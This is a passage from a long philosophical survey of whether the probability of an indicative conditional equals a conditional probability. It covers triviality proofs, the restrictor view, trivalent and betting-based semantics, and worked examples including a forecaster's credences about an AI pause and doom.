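Stalnaker proved the failure for "A, or if B, C" in his letter. Evidence of that form also causes failures. For example, when the forecaster rules out the pause worlds where her conditional is false, the conditional's probability rises from 0.50 to about 0.56. Bacon's result covers only evidence that contains no conditionals.

Giving up Reciprocity may be a smaller loss than it seems. The inference passes Adams' test, so wherever the thesis holds, the conclusion must still be fairly probable if all three premises are highly probable. On Bacon's view, however, true premises no longer guarantee a true conclusion.

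In *Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities without Triviality*, Pruss (2019) shows that any probability space can be extended to one with a new conditional that satisfies the thesis and a number of axioms about conditionals. So nobody can prove that a given person's credences rule out such a conditional. This doesn't show that the new conditional means what "if" means. If the thesis holds for the new conditional without restriction, Stalnaker's proof implies that it can't obey all of Stalnaker's logic.

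Satisfying the thesis for more nested sentences isn't always an advantage. *Sequence and Consequence* takes an example from Stefan Kaufmann. John is very likely to go to a party, but he dislikes Liam so much that he is very unlikely to go if Liam is going. It seems quite unlikely that John will go, if Liam will go if John does. On the sequence construction, however, this conditional must be exactly as probable as "John will go", because the thesis gives it the probability of "John goes" conditional on "if John goes, Liam goes", which is P(John and Liam go)/P(Liam goes|John goes) = P(John goes). Tree models can give it a lower probability, so the narrower version of the thesis may fit better here.

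A harder case with the die is "If it landed even, then if it landed low, it landed two", which seems certain because two is the only low even number. In van Fraassen's construction, the first even face in the sequence is a two with probability 1/3, and a two makes the inner conditional true. If it is a four or a six instead, we keep drawing until we reach a low face, which is a two with probability 1/3. The whole conditional therefore has probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/3, or 5/9. Ciardelli and Ommundsen use the example against theories like Khoo's, which they describe as keeping the standard laws of probability and giving up Adams' thesis for nested conditionals. Those laws allow at most 2/3 here, because "if it landed low, it landed two" has probability 1/3 and "even" has probability 1/2.

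A defender can reply that "if it landed even" changes the evidence on which the inner "if" depends. If we interpret the inner conditional with an urn that contains only even faces, it is certain. *Bernoulli Semantics and Ordinal Semantics for Conditionals* (Kaufmann 2022) compares Bacon's treatment of conditional parts with a version of repeated drawing that uses "local probabilities". Changing the urn in mid-sentence gives the right probability for the die, but the thesis is then no longer about a single proposition "if B, C" that means the same thing wherever it occurs.

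### A new attitude or a new proposition

Edgington's main objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that the shift in meaning seems to happen only in the theory. Suppose someone conjectures that if Ann isn't home, Bob is, and we have no opinion. Then we learn that at least one of them is home, and we accept the conjecture. We would naturally say that our attitude to the conjecture has changed, but on Stalnaker's theory we have become certain of a different proposition.

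The two can differ widely, as the forecast shows. When the informant rules out a pause without doom, the forecaster becomes certain of "if there is a pause, there will be doom". But the proposition she was considering a minute earlier, to which she gave a probability of 0.10, now has a probability of about 0.12. If a colleague had conjectured it then, she would now have to think that what the colleague said was probably false, even though she would agree completely with the same words said now.

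Edgington adds that the rule about live possibilities applies only when something has been ruled out. Suppose we start with a credence of 0.25 in each of the four combinations of Ann and Bob being in or out. We then become 0.95 confident that at least one of them is in, and 0.50 confident that Ann is. The conditional probability that Bob is in if Ann isn't rises from 0.50 to 0.45/0.50, or 0.90. But all four combinations are still live, so Stalnaker's rule gives us no reason to expect that Bob is in at the nearest world where Ann is out.

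The probabilistic version of the view handles this better. Our new confidence presumably came from something we learned, such as a neighbour's report that a light was on. Schultheis assumes, for simplicity, that a person's credences come from conditionalising rational initial credences on her information. If we remove the worlds without the report and draw from the rest, the conditional has a probability of 0.90. The drawback is that nearly anything we learn will change what the sentence expresses, even news that has nothing to do with Ann or Bob.

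Defenders need an independent reason to believe in a shift that speakers don't notice. Schultheis finds one in stand-offs, where two people with different evidence each seem to say something true although their conditionals conflict. Schultheis also allows the relevant information to belong to another person or to a group, which may explain why the shift goes unnoticed. Once everyone has heard the informant, they may interpret even the colleague's earlier words using the new information, and so agree that the colleague was right. It would then seem to them that the topic hasn't changed. But nobody who discusses the conjecture afterwards would have the earlier proposition in mind, so that proposition would play no role in practice.

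Edgington can explain the same reactions using only the supposition that Ann isn't home and a credence in Bob's being home that rises with the evidence. The rival view also provides truth conditions for conditionals and their compounds, but independent draws give the wrong probabilities for some of the compounds that people understand best. By 1984 Stalnaker seemed less sure that conditional judgements express propositions, although he has continued to treat his original theory as a serious candidate.

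## The view that "if" restricts the probability word

Stalnaker and his successors look for a proposition that "if there is no pause, there will be doom" expresses, and then ask how probable it is. Edgington denies that there is one. Both accounts treat the 50 percent as a measure of the conditional as a whole. In 1975, a year before he published his proof, Lewis described sentences in which "if" doesn't join two clauses into a whole. The linguist Angelika Kratzer extended his idea in 1986 to words such as "must". On the restrictor view, which grew out of their work, an if-clause narrows the cases that a word such as "usually" or "likely" ranges over. On this view, someone who says doom is 50 percent likely if there is no pause is not assigning a probability to a conditional.

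### From "usually" to "likely"

Lewis's argument concerned adverbs, and Khoo (2011), in *Operators or restrictors?*, explains it with the sentence "Usually, if John didn't work at home, he worked in his office". This seems true just when John worked in his office on most of the days he didn't work at home. Suppose that over 100 days he worked at home on 80, in his office on 5 and in a café on 15. The sentence is false, because he worked in his office on only 5 of the 20 days he didn't work at home. But the material conditional "John didn't work at home ⊃ he worked in his office" is true on 85 of the 100 days, so the sentence would be true if "usually" applied to that conditional.

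Moving "usually" into the consequent doesn't help, because the material conditional would then be true whenever John usually worked in his office. Suppose his office is in his house, he uses it most days, and he goes to a café whenever he works elsewhere. The conditional would be true because he usually works in his office, even though he never works there on days when he isn't working at home.

Lewis concluded that "usually" requires both a set of days to count and something to look for on those days. The if-clause supplies the days. Kratzer saw that "must" works the same way. The only one-eyed king in a standard pack is the king of diamonds, so "If John drew a one-eyed king, he must have drawn a red card" is true. If "must" applied to a material conditional, anyone certain that John drew some other card could also truly say that if he drew a one-eyed king, he must have drawn a black card.

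Charlow (2022), in *Triviality and the logic of restricted quantification*, draws a comparison with "Half the blocks are square if they're red", which means that half the red blocks are square. It would make no sense to look for a property, being square-if-red, that half of all the blocks have.

"Likely" works in the same way. The parts of "it is 50 percent likely that, if there is no pause, there will be doom" contribute to its meaning as follows.

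1. "50 percent likely" needs a set of cases and something to measure within it.
2. The if-clause supplies the cases. It removes the "Pause" row of the forecaster's table.
3. The main clause supplies what to measure, which is doom's share of the remaining cases. For the forecaster, that is 0.50.

No proposition made from both clauses receives a probability at any step. The sentence has the same structure as "the probability of doom, given no pause, is 50 percent", so we should expect people to treat the two as equivalent. This tendency was most of the evidence for Adams' thesis, and the restrictor view explains it without the thesis.

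### Yog's chess games

Kratzer's best-known illustration comes from Grice. Yog has played 100 games of chess, none of them drawn.

| | Won | Lost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Black | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Someone picks one of these games at random. There is an 8/9 probability that if Yog had white, he won, because he won 80 of his 90 games with white. There is a 1/2 probability that if he lost, he had black, because he had black in 10 of his 20 losses.

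The material conditional gives both sentences a probability of 9/10, because "white ⊃ won" and "lost ⊃ black" are both false only in the ten games that Yog lost with white. The restrictor view gets the two answers right because the if-clauses pick out different sets of games, one of 90 and the other of 20.

By Hájek's counting argument, no other proposition about colours and results could have a probability of 8/9 or 1/2, because the three kinds of game have probabilities of 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10, and no combination of these adds up to either number. Paul Égré and Mikaël Cozic turned the argument into a theorem about language in 2011. As Charlow presents it, they start with a language that can express "C has probability α, given A" for any α, and prove that no connective added to it can make "A→C has probability α" true in exactly the same cases.

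Égré and Cozic regarded Lewis's result as a discovery about what if-clauses add to a language, not as a problem. A probability word with an if-clause can express more than one applied to a single sentence, however complicated that sentence is. Logicians had already proved similar results about quantifiers, which also need a restriction to express everything people use them for. Kratzer was blunter in 2012, tracing the belief in conditional propositions to "a simple syntactic mistake".

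The view also suggests where Lewis's proof goes wrong. Vandenburgh (2020), in *Triviality Results, Conditional Probability, and Restrictor Conditionals*, accepts that the forecaster should be certain of the conditional after learning that there will be doom, and should give it 0 after learning that there won't. His objection is to how Lewis combines the two figures. Lewis weights them by the probabilities of doom and no doom in the whole table, 0.42 and 0.58. But the if-clause has already removed the pause worlds, so the right weights are the shares of doom and no doom in what remains:

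P(C|A) = P(C|A and C) × P(C|A) + P(C|A and not C) × P(not C|A).

For the forecaster, this is 1 × 0.50 + 0 × 0.50, or 0.50. Égré and Cozic had made the same criticism. Lewis's weights would be correct if the conditional were a proposition, true at some worlds in the table and false at the others, but on the restrictor view it is not a proposition.

### Conditionals with no word to restrict

"If there is no pause, there will be doom" is a bare conditional, meaning it has no visible modal or probability word. If "if" only restricts other words, it seems to have nothing to restrict here. Khoo describes two responses. Lewis treated "if" as ambiguous, so that it restricts in some sentences and joins two clauses in others. Kratzer proposed that bare conditionals contain a silent "must", which the if-clause restricts. In the simplest version, the bare conditional is true if doom occurs at every live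 world without a pause.

Some evidence supports the silent "must". Ciardelli (2021), in *Restriction without Quantification*, observes that "If Alice left, she went to London" seems to convey the same information as "If Alice left, she must have gone to London". It also sounds contradictory to add "but she might have left and gone to Paris".

The difficulty comes when people judge the probability of a bare conditional. Someone has rolled a fair die and hidden the result, and Alice guesses, "If the outcome is even, it is above three". Two of the three even faces are above three, so her guess seems 2/3 likely to be right. But "if the outcome is even, it *must* be above three" has no chance of being true, since the die may have landed on two.

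A restrictor theorist can reply that "it is 2/3 likely that, if the outcome is even, it is above three" contains no silent "must", because the if-clause can restrict "2/3 likely" instead. That is a good reply for a single sentence, but it doesn't obviously work when Alice says, "If the outcome is even, it is above three", and Bob answers, "That's 2/3 likely". "That" seems to refer to what Alice said. If her sentence contained a silent "must", Bob should have told her that she was certainly wrong.

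In another of Ciardelli's examples, a speaker says she will mention something she can't be sure of but thinks is a possibility, and then adds, "If Smith stole the jewels, she left the country". We understand her to mean that Smith may have left the country if she stole the jewels. It is hard to believe that the if-clause forms a grammatical unit with a word so far back in her speech.

Suppose an urn holds ten marbles, nine of them big, and eight of the big ones are red. A speaker predicts, "If you draw a big marble, it will be red", and a hearer replies, "The likelihood of that is 8/9". Charlow examines what "that" could refer to. Kratzer has suggested that it refers only to the consequent, "it will be red". That clause alone has a probability of 0.80 or 0.90, depending on the colour of the small marble, so to reach 8/9 the hearer would still need to get the restriction to big marbles from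 somewhere.

Alternatively, "that" could refer to the antecedent and consequent as a pair, with the antecedent restricting the probability word and the consequent being what it measures. Charlow isn't sure that anyone can develop this satisfactorily. Even if someone did, the hearer would be assessing something other than the proposition that, on Kratzer's account, the speaker asserted.

Charlow also admits some inclination to call the prediction false, since a big marble might not be red. This suggests that the prediction has a reading with a silent "must". The problem for Kratzer is that it has another reading too. When a colleague says "if there is no pause, there will be doom" and the forecaster answers "that's 50 percent likely", the forecaster doesn't mean there is a 50 percent chance that doom is inevitable without a pause.

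### Triviality with a silent "must"

On Kratzer's account, a bare conditional expresses a proposition, the one with the silent "must". Nate Charlow argued in *Triviality For Restrictor Conditionals* (2016) that this is enough to bring the triviality problem back. Kratzer told him that it makes no sense to wonder about the probability of that proposition. He replied that we have few tests for whether a sentence expresses a proposition, and that one of the clearest is whether it makes sense to give it a probability. Refusing to give the conditional a probability therefore concedes what followers of Adams had concluded from Lewis's proof, that conditionals don't express propositions.

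Charlow adapted two earlier proofs. The one based on Lewis's doesn't assume Adams' thesis. Suppose a person knows that there will be doom but thinks there may be no pause. Doom then occurs at every live world, including those without a pause, so "if there is no pause, there must be doom" is true. Charlow assumes that the same worlds are live from the standpoint of each live world. The must-claim is therefore true at all of them, and she gives it a probability of 1. If she knows instead that there will be no doom, she gives it 0 by the same reasoning. Charlow also assumes that people update their probabilities for must-claims by conditionalising on what they learn. By the law of total probability, a person who is unsure about doom must then give the must-claim the same probability as doom.

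For the forecaster, that would be 0.42. But in the simplest version of Kratzer's account, she can already tell that the must-claim is false and has probability 0, because she can't rule out worlds with neither a pause nor doom. So we have to give up one of the assumptions, and the obvious candidate is conditionalisation.

Charlow discusses this problem using a fair lottery with three tickets. Before anyone learns the result, "ticket 1 must have won" has a probability of 0. Its probability conditional on ticket 1 having won, calculated with the usual ratio, is also 0. Yet someone who *learns* that ticket 1 won becomes certain that it must have won.

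He responds by treating conditional probability as basic instead of defining it as a ratio. Someone who supposes that ticket 1 won can't also suppose that it might not have won, so under that supposition "it must have won" should have a probability of 1. The drawback is that the order of a conjunction now affects its probability. "Ticket 1 won, and it must have won" has a probability of 1/3, while "it must have won, and it did" has a probability of 0.

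Charlow thinks this is acceptable, since order already matters when "might" and "must" occur with "and". But this dependence on order weakens the proof. We get the forecaster's 0.42 by adding the probabilities of "doom, and the must-claim" and "no doom, and the must-claim". If the must-claim comes first in each conjunction, the sum is 0, which is the right probability for something she knows to be false.

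The other proof follows Bradley's, since the must-claim satisfies preservation. If we also assume that a must-claim true at a world stays true there as a person learns more, we reach Bradley's conclusion that either A or the conditional entails C. Charlow grants that this result is harmless if "must" ranges over all the live worlds where A is true. But Kratzer's full theory lets "must" range over only the most normal or relevant of those worlds. She needs this narrower range to explain why strengthening the antecedent fails, and the proof implies that it can never make a difference.

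But the assumption about learning more is doubtful. In Charlow's example, I think the marble hidden in your hand might be red, and that if it is red, it is large. Then I learn that it can't be large. I still think it might be red, so I now reject the conditional.

A defender of Kratzer can answer both proofs by saying that "must" expresses a different proposition once the evidence changes. Charlow knows of no definitive reply, but he finds this answer implausible because people can be wrong about what must be so even when their own information supports it. He also points out that a restrictor theorist who gives this answer is relying on the same defence as other believers in conditional propositions, rather than on her theory of grammar. That point seems right, and it is more secure than either proof.

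Vandenburgh replies that Charlow mixes two theories by building the conditional with a restricted "must" and then applying a probability function to the result as if it were an ordinary proposition. Charlow can answer that a probability function can represent what someone believes rather than a word in a sentence, and that if a bare conditional expresses a proposition, people can believe it to some degree.

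Vandenburgh therefore extends the restrictor view from language to belief. On this view, anyone who evaluates a conditional against a set of worlds restricts the set to worlds where A is true and evaluates C there. The forecaster's credence in the bare conditional is then 0.50, and neither proof applies to it. But this procedure is the Ramsey test, as Vandenburgh notes, and it makes the view hard to tell apart from Edgington's. The view keeps the proposition with the silent "must", but the forecaster's credence isn't a credence in that proposition.

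### What nobody can accept and what can't be true

By 2022, Charlow was defending a moderate version of the restrictor view. On this version, an if-clause restricts a probability word if the sentence has one. In a bare conditional, the silent word is a conditional operator like Stalnaker's rather than "must", so people can find what a speaker said more or less likely. Adams' thesis then holds wherever the conditional is independent of its antecedent, as it seems to be with the marbles. The thesis doesn't have to hold for someone who has just learned that C is false, so Lewis's third line fails.

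The problem returns in another form. Suppose the one small marble is white, and someone predicts, "If you draw a big marble, it will be red." It seems correct to say of this prediction, "If the marble isn't red, there's no chance that will be true." If so, the prediction has no probability at worlds where the marble isn't red. Its probability is then at most 0.80, the total probability of the worlds where the marble is red, but it was supposed to be 8/9.

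According to Charlow, triviality results of this kind confuse claims that can't be accepted together with claims that can't be true together. Nobody can accept together that the marble might be big, that it won't be red, and that if it is big, it will be red. It doesn't follow that the conditional is false at every world where the marble isn't red. Likewise, nobody can accept "It's raining, but it might not be," although it can rain while the evidence leaves the matter open.

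To make the distinction precise, Charlow needs a different account of what conditionals express. One option, taken by the philosopher Seth Yalcin, is to treat a conditional as a test that a body of information passes or fails. But Yalcin's theory gives every conditional a probability of 0 or 1, so it can't produce 8/9. Charlow prefers to treat a conditional as standing for the set of probability functions that make C certain given A. Someone who finds the prediction 8/9 likely is then eight times as confident in "given that it's big, conclude that it's red" as in "given that it's big, conclude that it isn't". On this theory, Adams' thesis isn't well formed, because no single probability function covers both C and the conditional.

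The theory leaves the numbers to the context. Charlow is plainly right that, given the facts about the urn, we should divide our confidence eight to one. But the natural way to get that ratio is to suppose that the marble is big and compare the number of big red marbles with the number of other big marbles, which is the calculation Adams began with.

### Operators that also restrict

Some theorists hold that "if" both joins two clauses and restricts other words, so they don't need to assume that bare conditionals contain an unpronounced word. In 2010, Anthony Gillies proposed that "if A, C" is true when C is true at every live world where A is true, and that "if" also adds A to the information against which we evaluate C. "If John didn't work at home, he must have worked in his office" therefore generalizes over live worlds twice, once through "if" and once through "must". If the same worlds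 are live from the standpoint of each live world, the second generalization adds nothing, and the conditional with "must" is equivalent to the one without it, as it should be.

Khoo replies that this doesn't extend to Lewis's original examples. Suppose John usually worked in his office when he wasn't at home, but for all we know he usually went to a café. "If John didn't work at home, he usually worked in his office" is true, though we aren't in a position to assert it. The natural extension of Gillies's theory makes it false, because in some worlds compatible with what we know, John usually went to a café.

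Gillies could remove the extra layer only by assuming that John's habits are the same at every live world, so that nobody could be unsure of them. That assumption would also erase the difference between "If John goes to San Antonio, he usually visits the Alamo", which describes his trips, and "If John goes to San Antonio, he must usually visit the Alamo", which is a conclusion from evidence.

The same thing happens with obligations. In a household where whoever did the yard work last year has to wash the dishes this year, "If John did the yard work, he has to wash the dishes" is true. But someone who knows only that John would have to do either the dishes or the garbage can't say that he *must* have to wash the dishes. Khoo claims only that Gillies's way of handling "must" won't carry over here, not that every operator theory will fail.

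In *How Conditionals Restrict*, Boylan proposes that "if" changes two things at once. It shifts evaluation to the closest worlds where A is true, and it limits what counts as possible there to worlds where A is also true. The limit on possibilities restricts any "must" or "might" in the consequent. If the consequent has no such word, the shift of worlds still gives the bare conditional truth conditions much like Stalnaker's.

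Boylan also objects that if English had a silent "must", we should expect to find it elsewhere. But "Either it's raining or it's snowing" can't mean that either it must be raining or it must be snowing, and "I doubt that it's raining" can't mean "I doubt that it must be raining". Kratzer would have to explain why the silent word appears only with "if". Boylan's theory doesn't need such an explanation, but his paper covers "must" and "might", not numerical probabilities. Whether his bare conditional would be 2/3 likely in Alice's case depends on how we choose the closest worlds, which was also the difficulty with Stalnaker's theory.

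Gillies's operator does worse with Alice's guess. It requires every even outcome that is still possible to be above three, so the guess is certainly false, as it is with a silent "must".

Ciardelli avoids this by separating what "if" contributes from what asserting contributes. "If" only restricts the live worlds to those where A is true. Someone who asserts the conditional expresses acceptance of C within that restricted set, which means holding that C is true in every world in it. That is why Alice can't assert her conditional outright and then add that the die might have landed on two. Someone who judges how probable the conditional is isn't accepting anything, so she measures C's share of the restricted set, which is 2/3 for Alice's conditional. This account needs no silent word, and it works the same way whether the probability comes in the same sentence or in Bob's reply. Ciardelli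 offers it as a precise version of Edgington's view.

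## Views that give conditionals a third or an intermediate value

When Bob says of Alice's guess about the die, "That's 2/3 likely", he seems to be saying how likely the guess is to be true. On Ciardelli's account, 2/3 is the right number, but it measures the proportion of even faces on which the consequent holds, not the chance that a proposition is true. Rothschild's *Capturing the Relationship between Conditionals and Conditional Probability with a Trivalent Semantics* opens with a similar pair of sentences: "It's likely that Georgia will join the E.U." and "It's likely that if Russia needs foreign aid, Georgia will join the E.U." Both seem to have the form "it's likely that x", with a conditional as x in the second.

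We can keep that form if a conditional can be true, false or neither. A probability word then applies only to the worlds where the conditional is true or false. Alice's guess, "If the outcome is even, it is above three", is true if the die lands on four or six, false if it lands on two, and neither if it lands on an odd number. Leaving out the odd numbers, the guess is true in two of the three remaining cases.

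### Called-off bets

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti published this idea in 1936. According to Mura's *Bypassing Lewis' Triviality Results* (2021), de Finetti's unpublished manuscripts show that he had developed the theory in detail by 1928. He modelled the conditional on a conditional bet.

| | "If A, C" | A bet on "if A, C" |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | True | Wins |
| A and not C | False | Loses |
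| Not A | Void | Is off, and the bettor gets her stake back |

Some prediction markets sell contracts that refund stakes if the antecedent turns out false. W. V. Quine described assertion similarly in 1950, writing that when the antecedent turns out false, a conditional affirmation is "as if it had never been made".

Edgington could agree so far, but defenders of the three-valued view also want to explain why people call conditionals true and false after the event. If someone says "if it rains, the match will be cancelled", and it rains and the organisers cancel the match, it is hard to see what more the remark would need to be true. Even Adams admitted that we feel compelled to say such an outcome verifies the conditional.

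The probability of a sentence X is now the chance that it is true, given that it is true or false:

P(X) = weight of the worlds where X is true / weight of the worlds where X is true or false.

An ordinary sentence is true or false at every world, so the denominator is 1 and the sentence's probability is unchanged. A conditional is true at the worlds where A and C both hold, and it is true or false at exactly the worlds where A holds. Its probability is therefore P(A and C)/P(A), which is P(C|A). For the forecaster's "if there is no pause, there will be doom", the probability is 0.40/0.80, or 0.50.

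*Certain and Uncertain Inference with Indicative Conditionals* uses betting odds to justify the definition of probability. The forecaster thinks a bet on her conditional is as likely to win as to lose, so at fair odds a win should double her stake. The conditional's probability is the inverse of that factor of two, or 1/2. Adams' thesis therefore follows from the truth table and the definition.

The pause worlds are left out of the calculation, so they no longer have to contribute to the conditional's probability. Hájek's counting argument doesn't apply either. It compares conditional probabilities with the weights of sets of worlds, but the probability of a three-valued sentence is a ratio of two such weights.

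### The weights in Lewis's proof

Lewis's second and third lines are correct on this view. If the forecaster learns that there will be doom, her conditional can no longer be false, so its probability is 1. If she learns that there will be no doom, it can no longer be true, so its probability is 0.

The mistake is in the first line, which weights these two results by the probabilities of doom and no doom in the whole table. The right weights are the shares of doom and no doom among the worlds without a pause, the only worlds where this conditional is true or false. Vandenburgh argued the same for the restrictor view. The two views are similar because, as Schwarz explains in *Lewis 1969 on the probability of conditionals*, a three-valued conditional marks out two regions. One restricts the worlds that count, and the other divides them into those where the conditional is true and those where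 it is false.

The law of total probability therefore fails for conditionals. Schwarz credits Daniel Lassiter with showing in 2020 that this failure blocks all the triviality arguments, including Bradley's argument from preservation. If C has no chance of being true and A has some chance, "if A, C" can be false but not true, so its probability is 0, as preservation requires. This holds even when neither A nor the conditional entails C.

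In *Trivalent Conditionals*, Égré, Rossi and Sprenger (2023) go further and derive Stalnaker's thesis, which covers sentences with conditionals inside them. They also generalise conditionalisation to cover learning a conditional.

### What a refund is worth

Someone who buys a bet and gets her money back hasn't ended up with nothing. Suppose the forecaster pays v for a ticket on her conditional. It pays 1 if there is no pause and there is doom, 0 if there is no pause and no doom, and v if there is a pause. The price is fair if it equals the ticket's expected payout:

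v = 0.40 × 1 + 0.40 × 0 + 0.20 × v.

So 0.80v = 0.40, and v = 0.50. In general, the fair price is P(C|A). In *On Trivalent Logics, Compound Conditionals, and Probabilistic Deduction Theorems*, Gilio, Over and colleagues (2023) use this calculation to replace "void" with a number. They think de Finetti's later work moved in this direction. One advantage is that "if A, A" always has the value 1, whereas on the three-valued table it is void whenever A is false.

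Richard Jeffrey and Robert Stalnaker had given conditionals the same values in 1994. They treated a conditional as a random variable, a quantity that takes some value at each world. Its value is 1 where A and C are true, 0 where A is true and C false, and P(C|A) where A is false. The probability of a sentence is its average value, weighted by the probabilities of the worlds. For the forecast, that is

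0.40 × 1 + 0.40 × 0 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.50.

All the worlds now count, and the ordinary rule for averages applies. Vann McGee's 1989 theory suggests what it means for a sentence to be half true in a pause world. He used selection functions like Stalnaker's, but held that the facts don't determine which function is right. If, for a given pause world, half the probability goes to functions that pick a doom world and half to functions that pick a world without doom, the conditional's expected truth value there is 0.50.

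On Jeffrey and Stalnaker's theory, the value in the pause worlds depends on the forecaster's credences. When she learns that there will be doom, that value rises from 0.50 to 1, so her sentence now stands for a different random variable. The theory thus avoids triviality in the same way as the views on which the content of "if" depends on the evidence. In *Multidimensional Possible-world Semantics for Conditionals*, Bradley makes the familiar objection that people seem to use conditionals to make claims about the world, and that the theory doesn't explain why the meaning of those claims should vary with the speaker's state of mind.

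Sanfilippo, Gilio and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilities of conditionals and previsions of iterated conditionals*, accept the first line of Lewis's proof and reject the next two. For the forecaster, "if there is no pause, there is doom" gets 0.98 given doom and 0.16 given no doom, as it does on van Fraassen's construction if the urn stays the same. The drawback is that "if there is doom, then if there is no pause, there is doom" also gets 0.98, although it sounds certain. Import-export would make it certain, so they reject import-export. McGee keeps import-export and revises the ratio definition of conditional probability for sentences that contain conditionals.

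### Coins that nobody tosses

Bradley tests the intermediate values with two coins. The first is fair. If nobody tosses it, "if someone tosses it, it will land heads" plausibly has the value 0.50. The second is either two-headed or two-tailed, and we don't know which. If it is two-tailed and nobody tosses it, Jeffrey and Stalnaker's rule might still give the conditional a value of 0.50, but the value should surely be 0, since a two-tailed coin can't land heads.

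To fix this, Bradley lets the value vary from world to world. Adams' thesis requires only that it average P(C|A) over the worlds where A is false. If the coin is as likely to be two-headed as two-tailed, whether or not anyone tosses it, the value can be 1 in the untossed worlds where the coin is two-headed and 0 in those where it is two-tailed. These values average 0.50, as the thesis requires.

Bradley's pairs of worlds make this possible. He calls what is true at the first world in a pair the facts, and what is true at the second the counter-facts. Sometimes the facts settle the counter-facts, as the temperature of the coffee and the chemistry of sugar settle whether the sugar would have dissolved. In other cases they do not, and perhaps no amount of evidence about the war could tell us whether the Allies would have lost if Hitler had captured Moscow. Bradley leaves open whether counter-facts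 are part of reality or only a formal device for assigning truth values.

His requirement that an indicative conditional be equally probable given A and given not A now yields Adams' thesis. When A is true, the two worlds are the same, so the conditional's probability given A is P(C|A). By the requirement, its probability given not A is also P(C|A), so its overall probability is P(C|A).

However, the coin example works only because we learn nothing about the coin from whether it is tossed. Suppose the person holding it usually tosses a two-headed coin and usually leaves a two-tailed one in her pocket.

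| | Tossed | Not tossed |
|---|---|---|
| Two-headed | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Two-tailed | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The probability of heads given a toss is now 0.45/0.50, or 0.90. For "if she tosses it, it will land heads" to have that probability, it must get another 0.45 from worlds where she doesn't toss the coin. Only 0.05 of that can come from worlds where the coin is two-headed. The other 0.40 must come from worlds where it is two-tailed and could not land heads.

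Bradley's requirement implies this result, as does any theory that keeps both Adams' thesis and the addition of probabilities. Cantwell (2022), in *Revisiting McGee's Probabilistic Analysis of Conditionals*, argues more generally that honouring the intuitions behind the standard counterexamples to McGee means giving up either the Ramsey test or the ordinary laws of probability. Cantwell would keep both and explain the intuitions by a second, causal reading of "if". In the example, 0.90 is the evidential answer, because news of a toss is good evidence that the coin is two-headed. The causal answer is 0.50, because tossing a coin doesn't change what is on its faces. Cantwell's explanation seems better than one on which two-tailed coins land heads, but it means that counter-facts fixed by the ordinary facts can't in general deliver Adams' thesis.

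### Two rules for "and"

Defenders of the three-valued view also have to decide what value "A and B" has when one of the two sentences is void. Bradley once defended a view of this kind, but gave it up because he thought nobody had a convincing account of compound sentences.

De Finetti's "and" makes a conjunction true if both parts are true, false if either is false, and void otherwise. "If the sun shines tomorrow, John will go to the beach, and if it rains, he'll go to the museum" can then never be true if the two antecedents can't both be true, because at least one part is always void. Yet it seems to have come true if the sun shines and John goes to the beach. In a starker example from Gilio and colleagues, someone will either toss or spin a double-headed coin. "If she tosses it, it will land heads" and "if she spins it, it will land heads" are both certain, but their conjunction has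 a probability of 0.

In 1968, William Cooper proposed a different "and". If one part of the sentence is void, the whole takes the value of the other part. The sentence about John is then true on a sunny day at the beach. *Certain and Uncertain Inference* adopts this rule.

Schwarz points out that, under Cooper's rule, adding a tautology to a conditional makes the whole sentence equivalent to the material conditional. Take "either it will snow or it won't, and if there is a pause, there will be doom". Without a pause, the conditional is void, so the sentence is true because the tautology is true. It is false only if there is a pause and no doom. The forecaster gave the conditional alone a probability of 0.10, but the whole sentence has a probability of 0.82, even though the remark about snow tells her nothing.

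This also explains why the probabilities of two earlier conjunctions, her main conditional with "there will be doom" and the same conditional with "there won't be doom", sum to 0.60. On Cooper's rule, at every pause world one of the two conjunctions is true, so their probabilities add up to that of "no pause ⊃ doom".

Gilio, Sanfilippo and colleagues avoid both problems by giving "and" intermediate values too. They treat the conjunction as a ticket on two conditional bets.

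- If both bets win, the ticket pays 1.
- If either loses, it pays 0.
- If one wins and the other is off, it pays the fair price of the bet that is off.
- If both are off, the buyer gets back what she paid.

Suppose a ticket combines two conditional bets: "if there is no pause, there will be doom, and if there is a pause, there will be doom". Doom without a pause has probability 0.40. In that case the first bet wins, and the second is off and worth 0.10. Doom despite a pause has probability 0.02, and then the second bet wins, while the first is off and worth 0.50. The ticket's fair price is therefore 0.40 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.50, or 0.05.

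| Sentence | De Finetti's "and" | Cooper's "and" | Gilio and Sanfilippo's "and" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tautology, and if there is a pause, doom | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| If no pause, doom, and if a pause, doom | 0 | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| If no pause, doom, and if a pause, no doom | 0 | 0.58 | 0.45 |

Ordinarily a conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts, or less probable than the sum of their probabilities minus 1. Gilio and colleagues prove that their "and" stays within these bounds. De Finetti's "and" falls below the lower bound in the coin example, where both parts have probability 1 and the conjunction should too. Cooper's exceeds the upper bound in the middle row of the table, where one of the parts has a probability of only 0.10.

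But the intermediate "and" fails on the examples that caused trouble for van Fraassen's random draws. When two antecedents can't both be true, the fair price of the ticket is always the product of the two conditional probabilities. So the conjunctions about the urns and the werewolf both get 0.25, when they should get 0 and 0.50. McGee's theory has the same result for a general reason. According to McGee's theorem, which Cantwell restates, the probabilities of the conditional-free sentences uniquely determine the probability of every compound. The theory therefore can't distinguish the two cases, which differ in whether a single hidden fact makes the conditionals true together or prevents them from being true together. A forecaster who thinks that doom mostly depends on how hard the technical problem is, whether or not there is a pause, should likewise give the middle sentence more than 0.05,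 and Bradley's triples can represent this.

### The proposal Lewis abandoned

Lewis once had a theory much like the three-valued one. He set it out in a textbook on confirmation theory that he was writing in 1969 and never finished. Oxford University Press published it in 2023 in a volume of his philosophical manuscripts.

On this proposal, "if A, C" has the truth conditions of A⊃C but also carries a "presupposition" that A is true. We find its probability by conditionalising on the presupposition, which gives P(A⊃C|A), and this equals P(C|A). Jackson later held that a conditional can be asserted only if this same quantity is high. The philosopher Daniel Nolan, reviewing the manuscripts in 2026, thinks the proposal fails for the same reasons as other attempts to equate the probability of a conditional with the conditional probability, especially when conditionals occur inside other sentences.

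Schwarz disagrees because the presupposition, like de Finetti's void, restricts the worlds over which we measure the probability. The resulting probabilities don't follow the laws that the triviality proofs rely on, so the proofs don't apply. He considers the proposal incomplete, because Lewis didn't say what a compound sentence presupposes when its parts have presuppositions.

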